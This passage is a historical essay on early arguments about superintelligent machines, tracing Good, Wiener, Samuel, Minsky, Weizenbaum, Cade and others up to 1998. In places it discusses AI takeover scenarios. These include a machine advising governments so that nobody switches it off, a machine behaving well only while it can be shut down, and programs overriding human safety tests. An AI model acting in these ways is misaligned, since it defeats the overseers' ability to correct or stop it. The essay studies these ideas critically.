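Clarke's machines mostly leave people alone. Two other writers, both in 1966, described machines that rule because governments build them to get ahead of other governments. According to the plot summary in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous machines, the United States and the Soviet Union in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* race to develop superintelligent computers, and one machine improves itself until it can take control of the planet. The film followed in 1970, and *Man and Machine in the 1960s* lists it with *Dr. Strangelove* among films about frightening relations between people and their technology. Like Good's summit of the American and Russian machines, the novel ends with one machine ruling the whole world, but the two authors disagree about whether that is desirable.

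Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, argued in the same year that the world was really heading towards such a dictatorship. He expected political leaders to realise slowly that somebody could build a machine of superhuman intelligence. Building one would take a major national effort, and a country that had paid for it would want full value, so it would use the machine to make important policy decisions. The government would then face an "awful dilemma". If it restricted the machine's data, the machine would make bad decisions, and if it did not, it would in effect have handed over the country.

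Cade then argued that governments would hand over control anyway, because a nation led by a superior and unemotional intelligence would quickly dominate the world, and somebody was therefore bound to build such a machine. The major nations would have to choose between adopting "mechanical ministers" and being dominated by nations that already had them. He expected this process to end in a single supreme authority over the Earth.

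The argument is a prisoner's dilemma. If a rival country hands its decisions to a machine, a government must do the same or fall under the rival's rule. If the rival does not, the government that hands over its decisions will dominate the world. Each government therefore does better by handing over, whatever the other does, but when both do so they end up worse off than if neither had.

The claim depends mostly on the word "quickly". Good decisions are only one source of national power, and even the best-advised government in Luxembourg would not quickly dominate Europe. If the advantage builds up slowly, rivals have time to copy the machine or agree on limits, but they have time for neither if it builds up as fast as Clarke's generations of a few months.

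Cade also gives a reason for early construction that Good never offered, though it applies to nations and not to the species. A country must build its machine early because the second country to build one may be too late. This race lowers everyone's chances of a docile machine. Ten more years of research might be well worth the wait for humanity, but a government that expects its rival to use those years to build will not wait.

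Agreement between the rivals would be a way out. In 1984 the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested to Guri Marchuk, a deputy premier of the Soviet Union, that they organise a meeting between specialists in artificial intelligence from America, Europe and Japan and their colleagues from the socialist countries. Such a meeting would at least have let each side learn what the other was doing, though it would not have bound anyone.

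In *The Tale of the Big Computer*, the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén (1966) imagines people ending up under machines without an arms race. His narrator looks back on the twentieth century from a time when computers wisely control human life. The first computers solved problems that had seemed insoluble and took over routine work, which made life freer and more pleasant. People adapted by spending more time maintaining and improving the machines as these became more valuable. Nobody in the story faces Cade's dilemma, because control passes to the machines through a series of small conveniences and there is no particular day on which anyone surrenders.

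### Forecasts for the general reader

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in the November 1970 issue of *Life*, reported working researchers saying something close to the rescue claim. It described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a block on a platform, push a ramp into place, roll up it and knock the block off. Darrach reported Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, and that a few months after it reached genius level "its powers will be incalculable". Other researchers thought this timetable wishful, and many said they would need fifteen years. But Darrach wrote that all of them agreed the machine would come and that it could "wipe out war and poverty".

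This evidence is second-hand, and Darrach was an excitable reporter. He called Turing "Ronald" and was sure he had caught the robot thinking the same thing he was. He did not report how anyone expected the machine to end war. None of the predictions came true on time, and the last deadline was 1985.

The article is, however, more careful about control than Clarke's essay. Darrach's sources expected officials to gradually delegate the economy and military planning to computers for efficiency and speed. According to Minsky, nothing guaranteed that the machines would then consider people's interests unless people made sure of it. Engineers could write a program to test every important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer able to write its own programs could presumably write one that overrode the test, even without malice.

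Minsky's answer to the suggestion of pulling the plug repeats Cade's dilemma. He said that switching off a system that runs a country's economy is "like cutting off its food supply", and that the Russians, only about three years behind, would then have America at their mercy. He and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that people had to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything essential to society's survival. Ross Quillian, another researcher, hoped that people and machines would work together without conflict, but said that if he had to choose, his loyalty would go to intelligent life "no matter in what medium it may arise". Someone who holds that view may consider an outcome a success even if no human beings survive.

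By 1974 the claim had been paired with a warning. In *The Ignorance Explosion*, Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's opening sentence almost word for word, changing "depends" to "may depend", as Muehlhauser's timeline shows. He then added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant, or develop another form of life. With the warning added, the claim is almost impossible to refute, since it allows for both outcomes. Lukasiewicz also wrote that a merely intelligent person could hardly hope to predict what an ultraintelligent device would do. If so, this counts against Good's sentence as much as against the warning, because saying that survival depends on the machine is also a prediction about what it would do.

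The British computer scientist Christopher Evans had perhaps the largest audience after Clarke. He worked at the National Physical Laboratory and died in October 1979, the year his book *The Mighty Micro* and its six-part television series came out. American publishers retitled the book *The Micro Millennium*, according to Afflictor's *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway* (2013). Evans argued that the microprocessor would amplify brain power as the steam engine had amplified muscle power, according to Reason's *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, a review of the American edition. Ashby had made the same comparison in 1956, when computers filled rooms and there was no cheap chip to point to.

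Evans predicted robotic lawn mowers, collision-proof cars and, eventually, ultraintelligent machines with powers far beyond our own. The publisher's blurb for the American edition, which Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium* reproduces, lists "ultra-informed machines programmed to solve world problems" alongside talking dolls. The word "programmed" passes over Good's hardest problem by suggesting that the machine will do what its makers intend, an old saying about computers that Good had grown tired of hearing by 1962.

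### Which assumptions the popular versions dropped

Of the four assumptions, these writers kept ability and enlarged it, from a machine that designs better machines to one that solves every problem. They most often dropped control. Clarke cut the docility condition out of Good's sentence, and the publisher of Evans's book took obedience for granted. Lukasiewicz accepted that machines might disobey but gave no safeguard against it. Jones and Cade wrote almost entirely about the loss of control, but as a catastrophe, so a reader could easily find the hope in some books and the fear in others without noticing that Good had put both in one sentence. Only Minsky and Papert, in Darrach's article, still treated control as something people had to secure first.

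Popular versions of the claim were vaguer about the danger the machine would save humanity from. Good had argued that humanity would die out without the machine. The troubles in Clarke's essay are mostly unemployment and boredom, which the machine itself causes. *Life* describes war and poverty as problems the machine could remove, but does not suggest that humanity will otherwise die of them.

The least noticeable loss was the claim's timing. Clarke left out the word "early", and Lukasiewicz kept it but did not say what the machine had to come before. Darrach's researchers gave dates for the machine but not for the disaster, so nobody could work out whether the machine would come in time.

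## Objections to handing human problems to machines, 1950–1984

Popular writers dropped the question of control, but a few people who knew computers well made it their main objection. The earliest was Norbert Wiener, whose *Cybernetics* had prompted Dubarle's article on the governing machine. He answered the article in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought such a machine was far too crude to seize power, but he feared that a few people might use it to strengthen their hold over everyone else, or that politicians without any machine might govern by methods as narrow as a machine's.

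Wiener thought the machine was weak because it could not account for the enormous range of things people might do, so it could dominate only a society whose members had become almost alike. A government that owned one would therefore have a reason to make its subjects more alike. Wiener was disputing the ability assumption, and he disputed control much as Dubarle had, by asking who owns the machine. He also gave a warning that applies to better machines too. A machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, and one that can learn might not decide as people would have. He wrote that people who throw their responsibility onto a machine will find it coming back to them.

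### The purpose put into the machine

Ten years later Wiener had a much higher opinion of the machines' abilities and was more worried about them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) drew on programs that had learned to play draughts. The best known was the work of Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Such a program scored features of a position, such as pieces won and lost or freedom of movement, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it reviewed its past games and adjusted the scoring to fit the games it had won. After ten to twenty hours of this it could beat the person who had programmed it.

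Wiener conceded that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. He gave the example of a driver who sees a wall too late to stop, even with good brakes. He also compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, a machine's owners may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. The owner of a bottle factory who sets it to produce as much as possible may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

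Speed does harm only if the machine is doing something its owners do not want, and Wiener thought this likely. He wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was thinking particularly of nuclear war. A machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games instead, and if the rules for winning left something out, it might win by those rules and destroy the country it was meant to defend.

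Wiener's best illustration is a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, "The Monkey's Paw", which he mentioned in 1960 and retold at length in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). In his version, a sergeant-major back from India shows an English working family a dried paw that grants three wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards a man comes from the factory where the son works to say that the son has died in an accident there and that the company, without admitting responsibility, offers the parents £200. They wish for their son back. When they hear knocking in the dark and realise it is their son, but not in the flesh, they use the last wish to send the ghost away.

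Wiener said that magic in stories like "The Monkey's Paw" is literal-minded, and that he expected the same of machines that learn. The father in the story wished for £200 but never said that he did not want it at the cost of his son's life, so the paw granted the wish through his son's death. A friend asked to help raise the money would not have needed telling, because the friend would already have wanted the son to live. People want a great many things that they never mention, and a machine that shares none of these wants has to be told every relevant one.

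This objection to the control assumption applies even to a machine that obeys perfectly. Good's aim of serving human beings is itself brief and leaves a great deal unspecified.

Wiener also argued in the *Science* article that slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but that the two do not go together. A clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a duller Roman must often have run his master's life. The comparison counts against Good's hope for a docile machine, but it isn't conclusive. The Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, whereas a machine's makers have some say in what it wants, though they can still make a mistake, as the owner of the monkey's paw did.

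Wiener also objected to haste. He called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use the new powers science gives them, the better. Five years later, Good wrote that survival depended on building a superintelligent machine early, but he did not answer Wiener's objection.

### Does a machine have intentions of its own?

Samuel, whose own program was among Wiener's evidence, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. Its apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by the programmer's rules. To believe anything else, Samuel argued, is to believe either in magic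 or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. IBM experts also reassured the general public, promising in a 1960 newspaper page that electronic brains were no threat to man's world (reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*).

Samuel's argument is effective against anyone who thinks that a draughts program secretly wants to win. It is much weaker against the example of the monkey's paw, which doesn't want anything either. The father intended to get £200, and his son died as a result, under rules the father did not know. Similarly, the owner of the bottle factory intended only to make bottles, and he went bankrupt. The problem lies in what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, because these are the ones the programmer has not thought about.

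Samuel made an exception for machines built as networks of artificial neurons with many parts joined at random, which he allowed might behave unpredictably and so be dangerous. The largest such networks at the time were nearer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, but he thought people would need to look at the matter much more closely if practical machines of this type were built. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuitry, so Samuel's reassurance did not cover the machine that Good wanted people to build.

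Samuel and Wiener disagreed more about the value of handing problems to machines. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described it as a serious attempt to deal with perplexing problems that people ought in all justice to delegate to machines. Samuel (1981), in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. He thought Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. He added that recent progress in computers would probably have made Wiener's obsession worse, had Wiener foreseen it.

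The record up to 1981 favours Samuel, since computers had done a great deal of good and no machine had brought about a catastrophe by taking an order literally. But no government had let a learning machine decide when to launch its missiles, so Wiener's main fear had not been tested. Wiener, like Samuel, held people responsible for what machines do. In February 1964, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer asked him about the prediction that people would build machines smarter than themselves. He replied that if this happened it would be "just too bad", but the machine would not be assassinating us: "That will be suicide." Holding people responsible reassured Samuel about machines but made Wiener worry about people.

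### Resting from thought

Wiener's fullest answer to the hope behind the rescue claim is his criticism, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, of the people he called gadget worshippers. They imagine that automatic machines will relieve them of difficult thinking, as a Greek philosopher might have done for his Roman owner. Wiener called this "palpably false". People normally reach their goals by comparing their progress with what they expected and turning back if something is wrong. If this feedback happens inside the machine, and nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished, its designers have to foresee every step in advance. They have to think harder than before, and do so at the beginning, when they know least.

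Norbert Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. He also doubted the "failsafe" devices then popular as a protection against accidental nuclear war. An engineer who knows that a pump may break down can arrange for it to empty itself instead of exploding. But nobody can design a harmless way of failing for a danger that nobody has recognised, and Wiener thought that a remote danger of exterminating the human species would be hard to recognise until it was close.

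Wiener accepted machines as aids to decision-making. For translation, he proposed that a machine offer many versions of a sentence and a human expert choose among them, which would also teach the machine. He wanted doctors to keep a similar role in diagnosis. He told U.S. News & World Report that systems that tell a government when to push the nuclear button were foolish, but that he would welcome systems that showed what would happen if it did, and when not to. This is close to Good's idea of the machine as adviser. It works as long as a person can tell a good translation from a bad one, but the expert's choice would become a formality if the machine far surpassed everyone.

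Wiener also suspected that some people wanted machines to decide so that nobody would have to answer for the result. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to settle whom they will eat first, and a firing squad gets some blank cartridges among the live ones. Wiener expected that an official who started a nuclear war would ease his conscience similarly. Machines also appeal to powerful people because, unlike human subordinates, they never talk back. The American critic Lewis Mumford made a related point in the same year. According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, he thought that the most serious weakness of large authoritarian systems had been their dependence on people who sometimes disobeyed, and that automation had now removed it. A machine that obeys perfectly may therefore be safe for its owners but remove one of the protections other people have against them.

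Wiener concluded that the future would be a harder struggle against the limits of human intelligence, not "a comfortable hammock in which we can lie down".

Twenty years later Minsky took up the same theme in his afterword to the 1984 edition of Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. He expected people to stop telling computers how to do things and to describe only what they wanted, leaving very knowledgeable programs to work out the method. He warned that it is always dangerous to give up responsibility for understanding how our wishes will come true. The more methods a servant can choose from, he wrote, the more can go wrong, and people may discover too late that the servant has misunderstood the goal. He cited "The Monkey's Paw" and the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener had.

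Minsky argued that "our goals themselves are ambiguous", a further problem that Wiener had mostly passed over. Wiener wrote as though people have a purpose they really desire and the difficulty lies in communicating it. Minsky thought this too simple a picture of the mind, though people like to think they have a self inside them with clear wishes that they merely have trouble expressing. If their goals are ambiguous, there may be no complete set of instructions to give a machine. For example, somebody who wants both to be famous and to be left alone will not be satisfied by a machine that reads his mind correctly.

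Minsky thought the greatest risk would come when people designed programs that made themselves more and more powerful. He suggested that people would be tempted to do this partly to avoid the effort of working out what they wanted, just as a person with three wishes might well use the first to ask the genie what to wish for. A slight carelessness in designing such powerful machines could be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours, perhaps with the well-meant aim of protecting us from ourselves. In 1970 Minsky had worried that a computer might write a program to override the tests that protected people. By 1984 he also doubted that people could say exactly what the tests should protect.

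### Decisions that computers ought not to make

All these objections rest on the assumption that it would be fine to hand a problem to a machine if the machine were good enough. Joseph Weizenbaum, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagreed. He had written Doctor, the program whose psychiatric interviews Clarke described in *Playboy*, and the response to it dismayed him. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists suggested that clinics short of therapists could use such a program, and that one computer might handle several hundred patients an hour. This was a small-scale version of the rescue claim, in which a machine meets a need that people cannot.

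Weizenbaum answered in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), with judges as his main example. John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and ran Stanford University's laboratory for it, had asked him in a debate what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. McCarthy thought the answer was nothing, and that researchers could therefore properly try to build machines that decide court cases. Weizenbaum called the question itself obscene. He argued that people understand one another because they have bodies, have been children and have cared for other people, and that they could never put much of what they learn this way into words. In his view, a computer's intelligence, however great, would be alien to human concerns.

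Weizenbaum's objection went beyond arguments about ability. He wrote that the limits on using computers are ultimately a matter of "ought", not "can". He rejected the automatic psychiatrist as immoral, whether or not engineers could make it work, and said the same of any computer system that replaced a human function involving respect, understanding and love between people. His objection would hold even if humanity were in danger and a machine able to save it could be built in time and controlled.

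Weizenbaum's objection to letting computers act as judges has force, but it is hard to say exactly what it rests on. Suppose that a program and a human judge would give a thief the same sentence. The thief can ask the judge for reasons and blame her if they are bad, and he knows that she could herself be poor or frightened. That seems worth something. But suppose that the human judges in his city give longer sentences to people of his race, and that the program doesn't. He might then think that being judged by a human was not worth several more years in prison. Weizenbaum would probably say that the city should get better judges. It should, but they would come too late for a thief who has to go to court this week.

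McCarthy replied in a review called *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). He stood by his question about judges, provided that it read "eventually tell", and especially if it was limited to things that one human being can reliably teach another. This is a neat amendment, because it excludes what Weizenbaum cared about most, the understanding that people get by living and cannot teach. He complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, so that it was hard to know what he believed. (There is something in this. Weizenbaum's best-known conclusion is that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", where "now" suggests that the answer might change if computers became wise.)

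McCarthy was most alarmed by the idea that some research should not be done because it rests on an "obscene" picture of human beings. He wrote that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by the authorities, and he asked readers to imagine the book as the bible of an office with power over research. The danger is real, since one official may call obscene what another considers a medical advance. But this is an objection to letting officials enforce Weizenbaum's principle, and a judge could still choose never to hand a verdict to a machine. Changing "tell" to "eventually tell" also doesn't answer someone who says that the machine should not judge even if it knows everything a judge knows.

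Weizenbaum also criticized people who thought the development of computers was inevitable. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at Weizenbaum's own institute, had expressed this view in a magazine in 1964, beside an interview with Wiener. He said that stopping computers was like trying to keep a river from flowing to the sea, and that people could only build dams and waterworks to control the flow. Weizenbaum wrote that the myth of inevitability is a powerful tranquilliser of the conscience, because it takes responsibility from everyone who believes in it. He insisted that "there are actors", and cited the false records that the American armed forces had kept of their secret bombing of Cambodia. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the country's most senior military officer, told senators it was unfortunate "that we had to become slaves to these damned computers". The computers had produced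 false reports only because officers wanted them and programmers had written the software.

Weizenbaum was challenging the argument for speed, which is easier to make if somebody is bound to build the machine anyway. He was right that this belief is convenient, but it may still be true. In Cade's race, a government that refuses on its own does not stop the process and may only lose. Weizenbaum's point does show that the participants, unlike a river, are people who could make an agreement. Wiener had said something similar in the same magazine as Fano. He thought nobody could destroy the knowledge that made computers possible, but people who invent a new weapon don't have to use it immediately.

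Weizenbaum also argued that computers had rescued existing institutions rather than people. Computers were commonly said to have arrived "just in time" to handle the paperwork and defence of a growing America, but he thought they had arrived in time to spare its institutions from having to change. Without computers, for example, local communities might have run their own welfare services, whereas computers let the government centralise them. This bears on the danger assumption, because people who say that only a machine can manage a problem may mean that only a machine can manage it while everything else stays as it is. The objection is strong when applied to welfare administration but weak for a threat such as an asteroid.

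### When the machine succeeds

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener recalled a dinner at which a group of doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, discussed the possibility of curing old age. He found the prospect terrifying, above all for the doctors. He reasoned that humanity could not survive if every life were prolonged indefinitely, so doctors would have to decide whose lives to end or stop prolonging. Patients would then see their doctors as both saviours and executioners. This would happen even though the cure did exactly what people have always asked for.

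Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) had already imagined such a rescue by machines. An inventor named Sledge, whose discoveries have led to a war that destroyed most of his planet, builds robots called humanoids to prevent another. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They end war, crime and drudgery, and they spread from planet to planet. They also take away kitchen knives, forbid dangerous sports and do all the work, because they do it better and more safely. Anyone who resists or is unhappy undergoes brain surgery and is then content. Sledge tries to destroy the humanoids but fails, and they operate on him too. The story ends with a man sitting with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do. In 1980 the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas was similarly gloomy, calling artificial intelligence the most depressing of all ideas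 about the future of the species.

A better machine would remove the objection that the machine would fail us, but not the objection that its success would itself harm us. A monkey's paw that understood what the father cared about would have found the £200 somewhere else. Weizenbaum objected to a machine sitting in judgment at all, so a better machine would not have satisfied him.

Williamson's story contains both objections. *AI Risk & Opportunity* classes it as a case of what Bostrom later called perverse instantiation, in which a machine carries out a goal in a way its makers never intended. The brain surgery fits that description. A better directive might have made the humanoids respect people's choices, return the knives and leave unhappy people alone. But they would still do every job better than any person could, so anyone who wanted to be needed would have nothing to do.

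How much this remaining harm matters depends on what the machine is for. If people would otherwise die out, as Good believed, most would presumably choose to live with folded hands, and they could look for a purpose afterwards. If the machine would only relieve them of work and of problems they could manage themselves with some trouble, as in much of the popular writing, they would be giving up a great deal for convenience.

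## Good's second thoughts, 1970–1998

Good grew more worried about the machine he had asked people to build. He revised his case for it in print in 1970 and 1982, and in 1998 he wrote that he suspected the opposite of his original claim was true.

### The association and the power switch, 1970

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had yet to arrive, and repeated his argument that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He emphasised its dangers as well as its promise, and proposed that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good argued that even if the chance of getting the machine soon was small, the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to think about it.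 In a world of 3.7 billion people, a 1 per cent chance of a machine that kills everyone amounts to an expected loss of 37 million lives.

Good hoped that people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and safeguards by 1980, four years before the earliest date in his revised range for the machine. Nobody seems to have founded the association by then. Good's curriculum vitae in Good (2004) lists a seat on the founding committee of a society for artificial intelligence in 1965, but that society studied how to make machines intelligent rather than what to do about them afterwards.

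Some people had suggested that humans keep control of the machine's power supply. Good thought this was no guarantee, because he pictured the machine as an adviser. A government that takes its advice on everything else will probably also take its advice on who should operate the switch and how to treat people who want the machine turned off. The machine could therefore arrange matters so that nobody with access to the switch would use it. Even without a fear of death, it would have some reason to do this, because almost any task, such as managing the harvest, requires it to stay on. In the same year Minsky told *Life* that a country would not dare to switch off the computer that ran its economy. On Good's account, even a country willing to do so might fail.

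Good concluded that people must, if possible, watch the machine's "motivation", "just as we should with politicians", returning to his 1959 concern with the machines' aims. The comparison with politicians is a little too comforting. Voters learn about a politician's motives from his rivals and from journalists, and they can guess a good deal because they are human too. They would have much less evidence about a machine's motives, since a machine that behaved well only while people could switch it off would have the same record as one that meant well.

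Good still hoped for a rescue. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", in contrast to the press-button war that people feared, which would be based on computerised cooperation between nations. Computers could plausibly help with this without being cleverer than people, for example by searching thousands of possible treaties for one that both sides prefer to an arms race. But each government would have to trust the data that the other supplied, which was the main difficulty in 1970.

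### A world with nobody in it

Good also considered how bad it would be if machines took over and people died out. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, their society might go on in a complex way but would apparently be pointless, "because there would be no one there to be interested". He called this a zombie world and gave it a utility of zero, where utility measures how good or bad a state of affairs is for those who experience it. He ranked it above many human societies, in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury, because he thought their utility was below zero.

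The arithmetic is right, since a world without experience contains no suffering. But a miserable society can improve if it survives. Suppose a society scores minus 1 in each of ten bad centuries and plus 1 in each of the thirty that follow. Its total is plus 20, compared with zero if zombies replace it at the start. Good partly allowed for this by ranking such societies only "while in the condition described". Still, a takeover would replace whatever society existed at the time, rather than the worst societies in history, along with everything its descendants might have become.

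The ranking also changes what counts as a rescue. In 1965 Good had written as though survival was the goal, but if some ways of surviving are worse than extinction, a machine that keeps the species alive in misery has not rescued it. Ross Quillian said in *Life* that his loyalty was to intelligent life in any medium, whereas Good thought that life also had to be conscious.

### Asking the machine what is right, 1982

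In *Ethical Machines* (1982), Good returned to the question of how to give a machine the right aims, which he had left open in 1959. He imagined a machine that would infer theories of ethics from examples of conduct that people call ethical. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write the theory down first. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" never thought to say that his son mattered more than £200, but a machine that had studied a few thousand families would have learned this.

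Examples can fit more than one ethical theory, however. Suppose that in every example somebody keeps a promise, and that keeping it also turns out best for everyone. The machine could infer that people should keep their promises, or that they should do whatever turns out best. The two theories give different answers if a dying man makes his son promise to bury the family fortune with him and the town needs a hospital. For a Bayesian machine, if one theory makes an observed judgement three times as probable as the other does, the odds between them change by a factor of three. (Good told Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that the logarithm of this factor, the "weight of evidence", had been an obsession of his since he worked with Turing.) Examples that are equally probable under both theories don't change the odds, however many the machine sees. The people who choose the examples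 can also be wrong about ethics, as many were in 1800, when they would have offered respectable slave owners as examples of ethical conduct.

Good had his own theory, a Bayesian version of utilitarianism. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most utility, added up over everyone. A Bayesian who is unsure of the results multiplies the utility of each possible result by his degree of belief in it, adds up the products, and chooses the act with the highest total. If one drug will certainly give a patient ten more years, and another has an even chance of giving thirty years or none, the risky drug is worth fifteen years and is the right choice if only years matter. The calculation is easy once somebody has supplied the utilities, but people disagree mostly about what the utilities are.

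A machine that combined this theory with Good's 1970 ranking would also count a society's extinction as an improvement if it judged that the society was miserable and always would be. Good could answer that an ultraintelligent machine would find a way to make the people happy, which scores higher still. It probably would, but their lives would then depend on its estimate of how happy it could make them.

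Good complained that after 2,500 years the problems of philosophy were "nowhere near solution", and asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an adequate ethical machine. He wrote that one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them.

This plan is circular. People would ask the machine what is right because they do not know what aims to give it. But by then they have built it with aims they have no particular reason to trust, and its answer may serve those aims. An engineer's mistake can make a bridge fall down, but a mistake about ethics has no such obvious result. People learn nothing if they accept only the answers that match what they already believe, and if they accept answers that shock them, they cannot easily tell a moral discovery from a mistake or a trick.

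A defender of Good can reasonably reply that the machine answering the question only has to be honest and do nothing except answer. That is a weaker requirement than being good, and people can test the machine's honesty on questions whose answers they know. They can also check arguments they could never have found, as a student can follow a proof that took a genius to discover. Suppose the machine points out to a slave owner in 1800 that he would think it wrong for anyone to enslave his own children, and that he cannot name a difference that justifies enslaving other people's. He can see this for himself without trusting the machine. Besides, if people never ask, they will go on acting on an unfinished ethics, as they always have.

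I think this reply reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. Mathematicians start from agreed axioms, but people disagree about the premises of ethics, so a sufficiently clever advocate might find a plausible argument for almost anything. People would also have to make the machine honest, and confine it to answering, before they asked it anything. Good's own argument about the power switch illustrates how much a machine might achieve merely by giving advice. Yudkowsky later also wanted a machine to work out much of human values for itself, but he insisted that its makers had to get its goals right first.

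### The biography that nobody read aloud, 1998

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award, and he supplied a playful biography written in the third person. In it he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which he said he had written "during the Cold War", and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote that because of international competition "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and that he thought we were lemmings.

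Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a Gizmodo essay taken from Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, describes how Barrat came across it. After Good's death in 2009, he went to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had been a professor, and met Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for nearly thirty years. He asked her whether Good had ever discussed the intelligence explosion, and whether a computer could save the world again, as Colossus, the British codebreaking computer, had helped to do in the war. Good had helped to specify a version of Colossus, but it did what its operators set it to do, so it was a poor guide to controlling an ultraintelligent machine. Pendleton said that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but she needed time to remember the occasion. On Barrat's last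 day in town, she gave him a copy of the biography among some other papers, and he read it in his car.

The document is fairly strong evidence of what Good thought in 1998. He wrote it for an event where others might well have heard it, repeated his old sentence in full to correct one word, and gave a reason. Pendleton also mentioned his change of mind before she found the document, though she may simply have been remembering the document.

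Barrat published only a few sentences of the biography, with gaps, in a book about how artificial intelligence might end the human era. He also makes small mistakes elsewhere, such as giving Good's birth year as 1915 and placing his codebreaking in Hut 18, where MacTutor's *Irving John Good* gives 1916 and Hut 8. These mistakes don't show that he misquoted Good. Barrat thought that probably only Pendleton knew the biography existed, but Good had submitted it, so somebody at the society presumably had it too. At least some of what Good wrote for the award became public. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* reproduces a passage from his acceptance speech about Turing and chess. Unlike the biography, that passage is in the first person, so it may come from a separate text.

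Good does not seem to have pressed the point. When Banks interviewed him in December 1993, he showed no sign of regret as he explained how the 1965 paper came about and described its suggestion that artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters. His 2004 curriculum vitae lists the award but mentions neither the ultraintelligent machine nor any change of view. In about 2005 Virginia Tech reissued three pages of the paper, which the catalogue describes simply as a reprint. None of this contradicts the biography. The interview took place five years earlier, people do not put their doubts in a curriculum vitae, and somebody else may have arranged the reprint. But Good wrote only that he suspected humanity was heading for extinction, and if he had been sure, he would probably have told more people.

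The biography is hardly evidence that Good was right. He gave one reason for "extinction", in half a sentence, and had earlier given even less for "survival".

### What the change of one word involved

Good changed his conclusion from survival to extinction mainly by giving up one of the four assumptions, that people could control the machines. In 1965 he allowed that a machine might be docile, but in 1998 he thought people could not stop the machines from taking over. He still assumed the machines would be very able, since they would have to be to take over against people's wishes. In 1959 he had thought either Utopia or extermination was possible, so his 1998 view was closer to his earliest one than to his famous one from 1965.

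Good's view of the danger changed too. In a passage of the 1965 paper that Barrat quotes, he wrote that the machines might solve the social problems they created and those created by "microbes and men", and that people would fear, respect and perhaps even love them. He later tied the paper's opening sentence to the Cold War, suggesting that its urgency belonged to that period. This supports Barrat's guess that Good had nuclear weapons in mind, as does the title of a piece he published in 1966, *The probability of war*. In the 1998 lines that Barrat published, the machines are the only danger.

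The reason Good gave is puzzling, because competition between nations was at least as fierce in 1965. He seems to have changed his mind about where it would lead. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines agreeing to merge, and in 1970 he still had some hope of press-button peace. By 1998 he reasoned much as Cade had about rival governments. Lemmings, which in the legend follow one another over a cliff without thinking, are a poor comparison for the governments in Cade's race, which consider the danger carefully and continue anyway. But competing nations can still reach agreements. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, America, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. An agreement about computers would be harder to make, because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from far away but cannot detect a program.

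Good had wanted the machine built early so that it would arrive before the disaster. If the machine is the disaster, building it early only leaves people less time to prepare. Good probably did not mean his corrected sentence literally. Read that way, it implies that people who built the machine late, or never, would be safe, but he thought that nobody could prevent the takeover. In 1965 he had in effect been telling people what to build, but in 1998 he was only predicting what would happen to them.

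## Moravec's Mind Children: machines as heirs and as insurance, 1988

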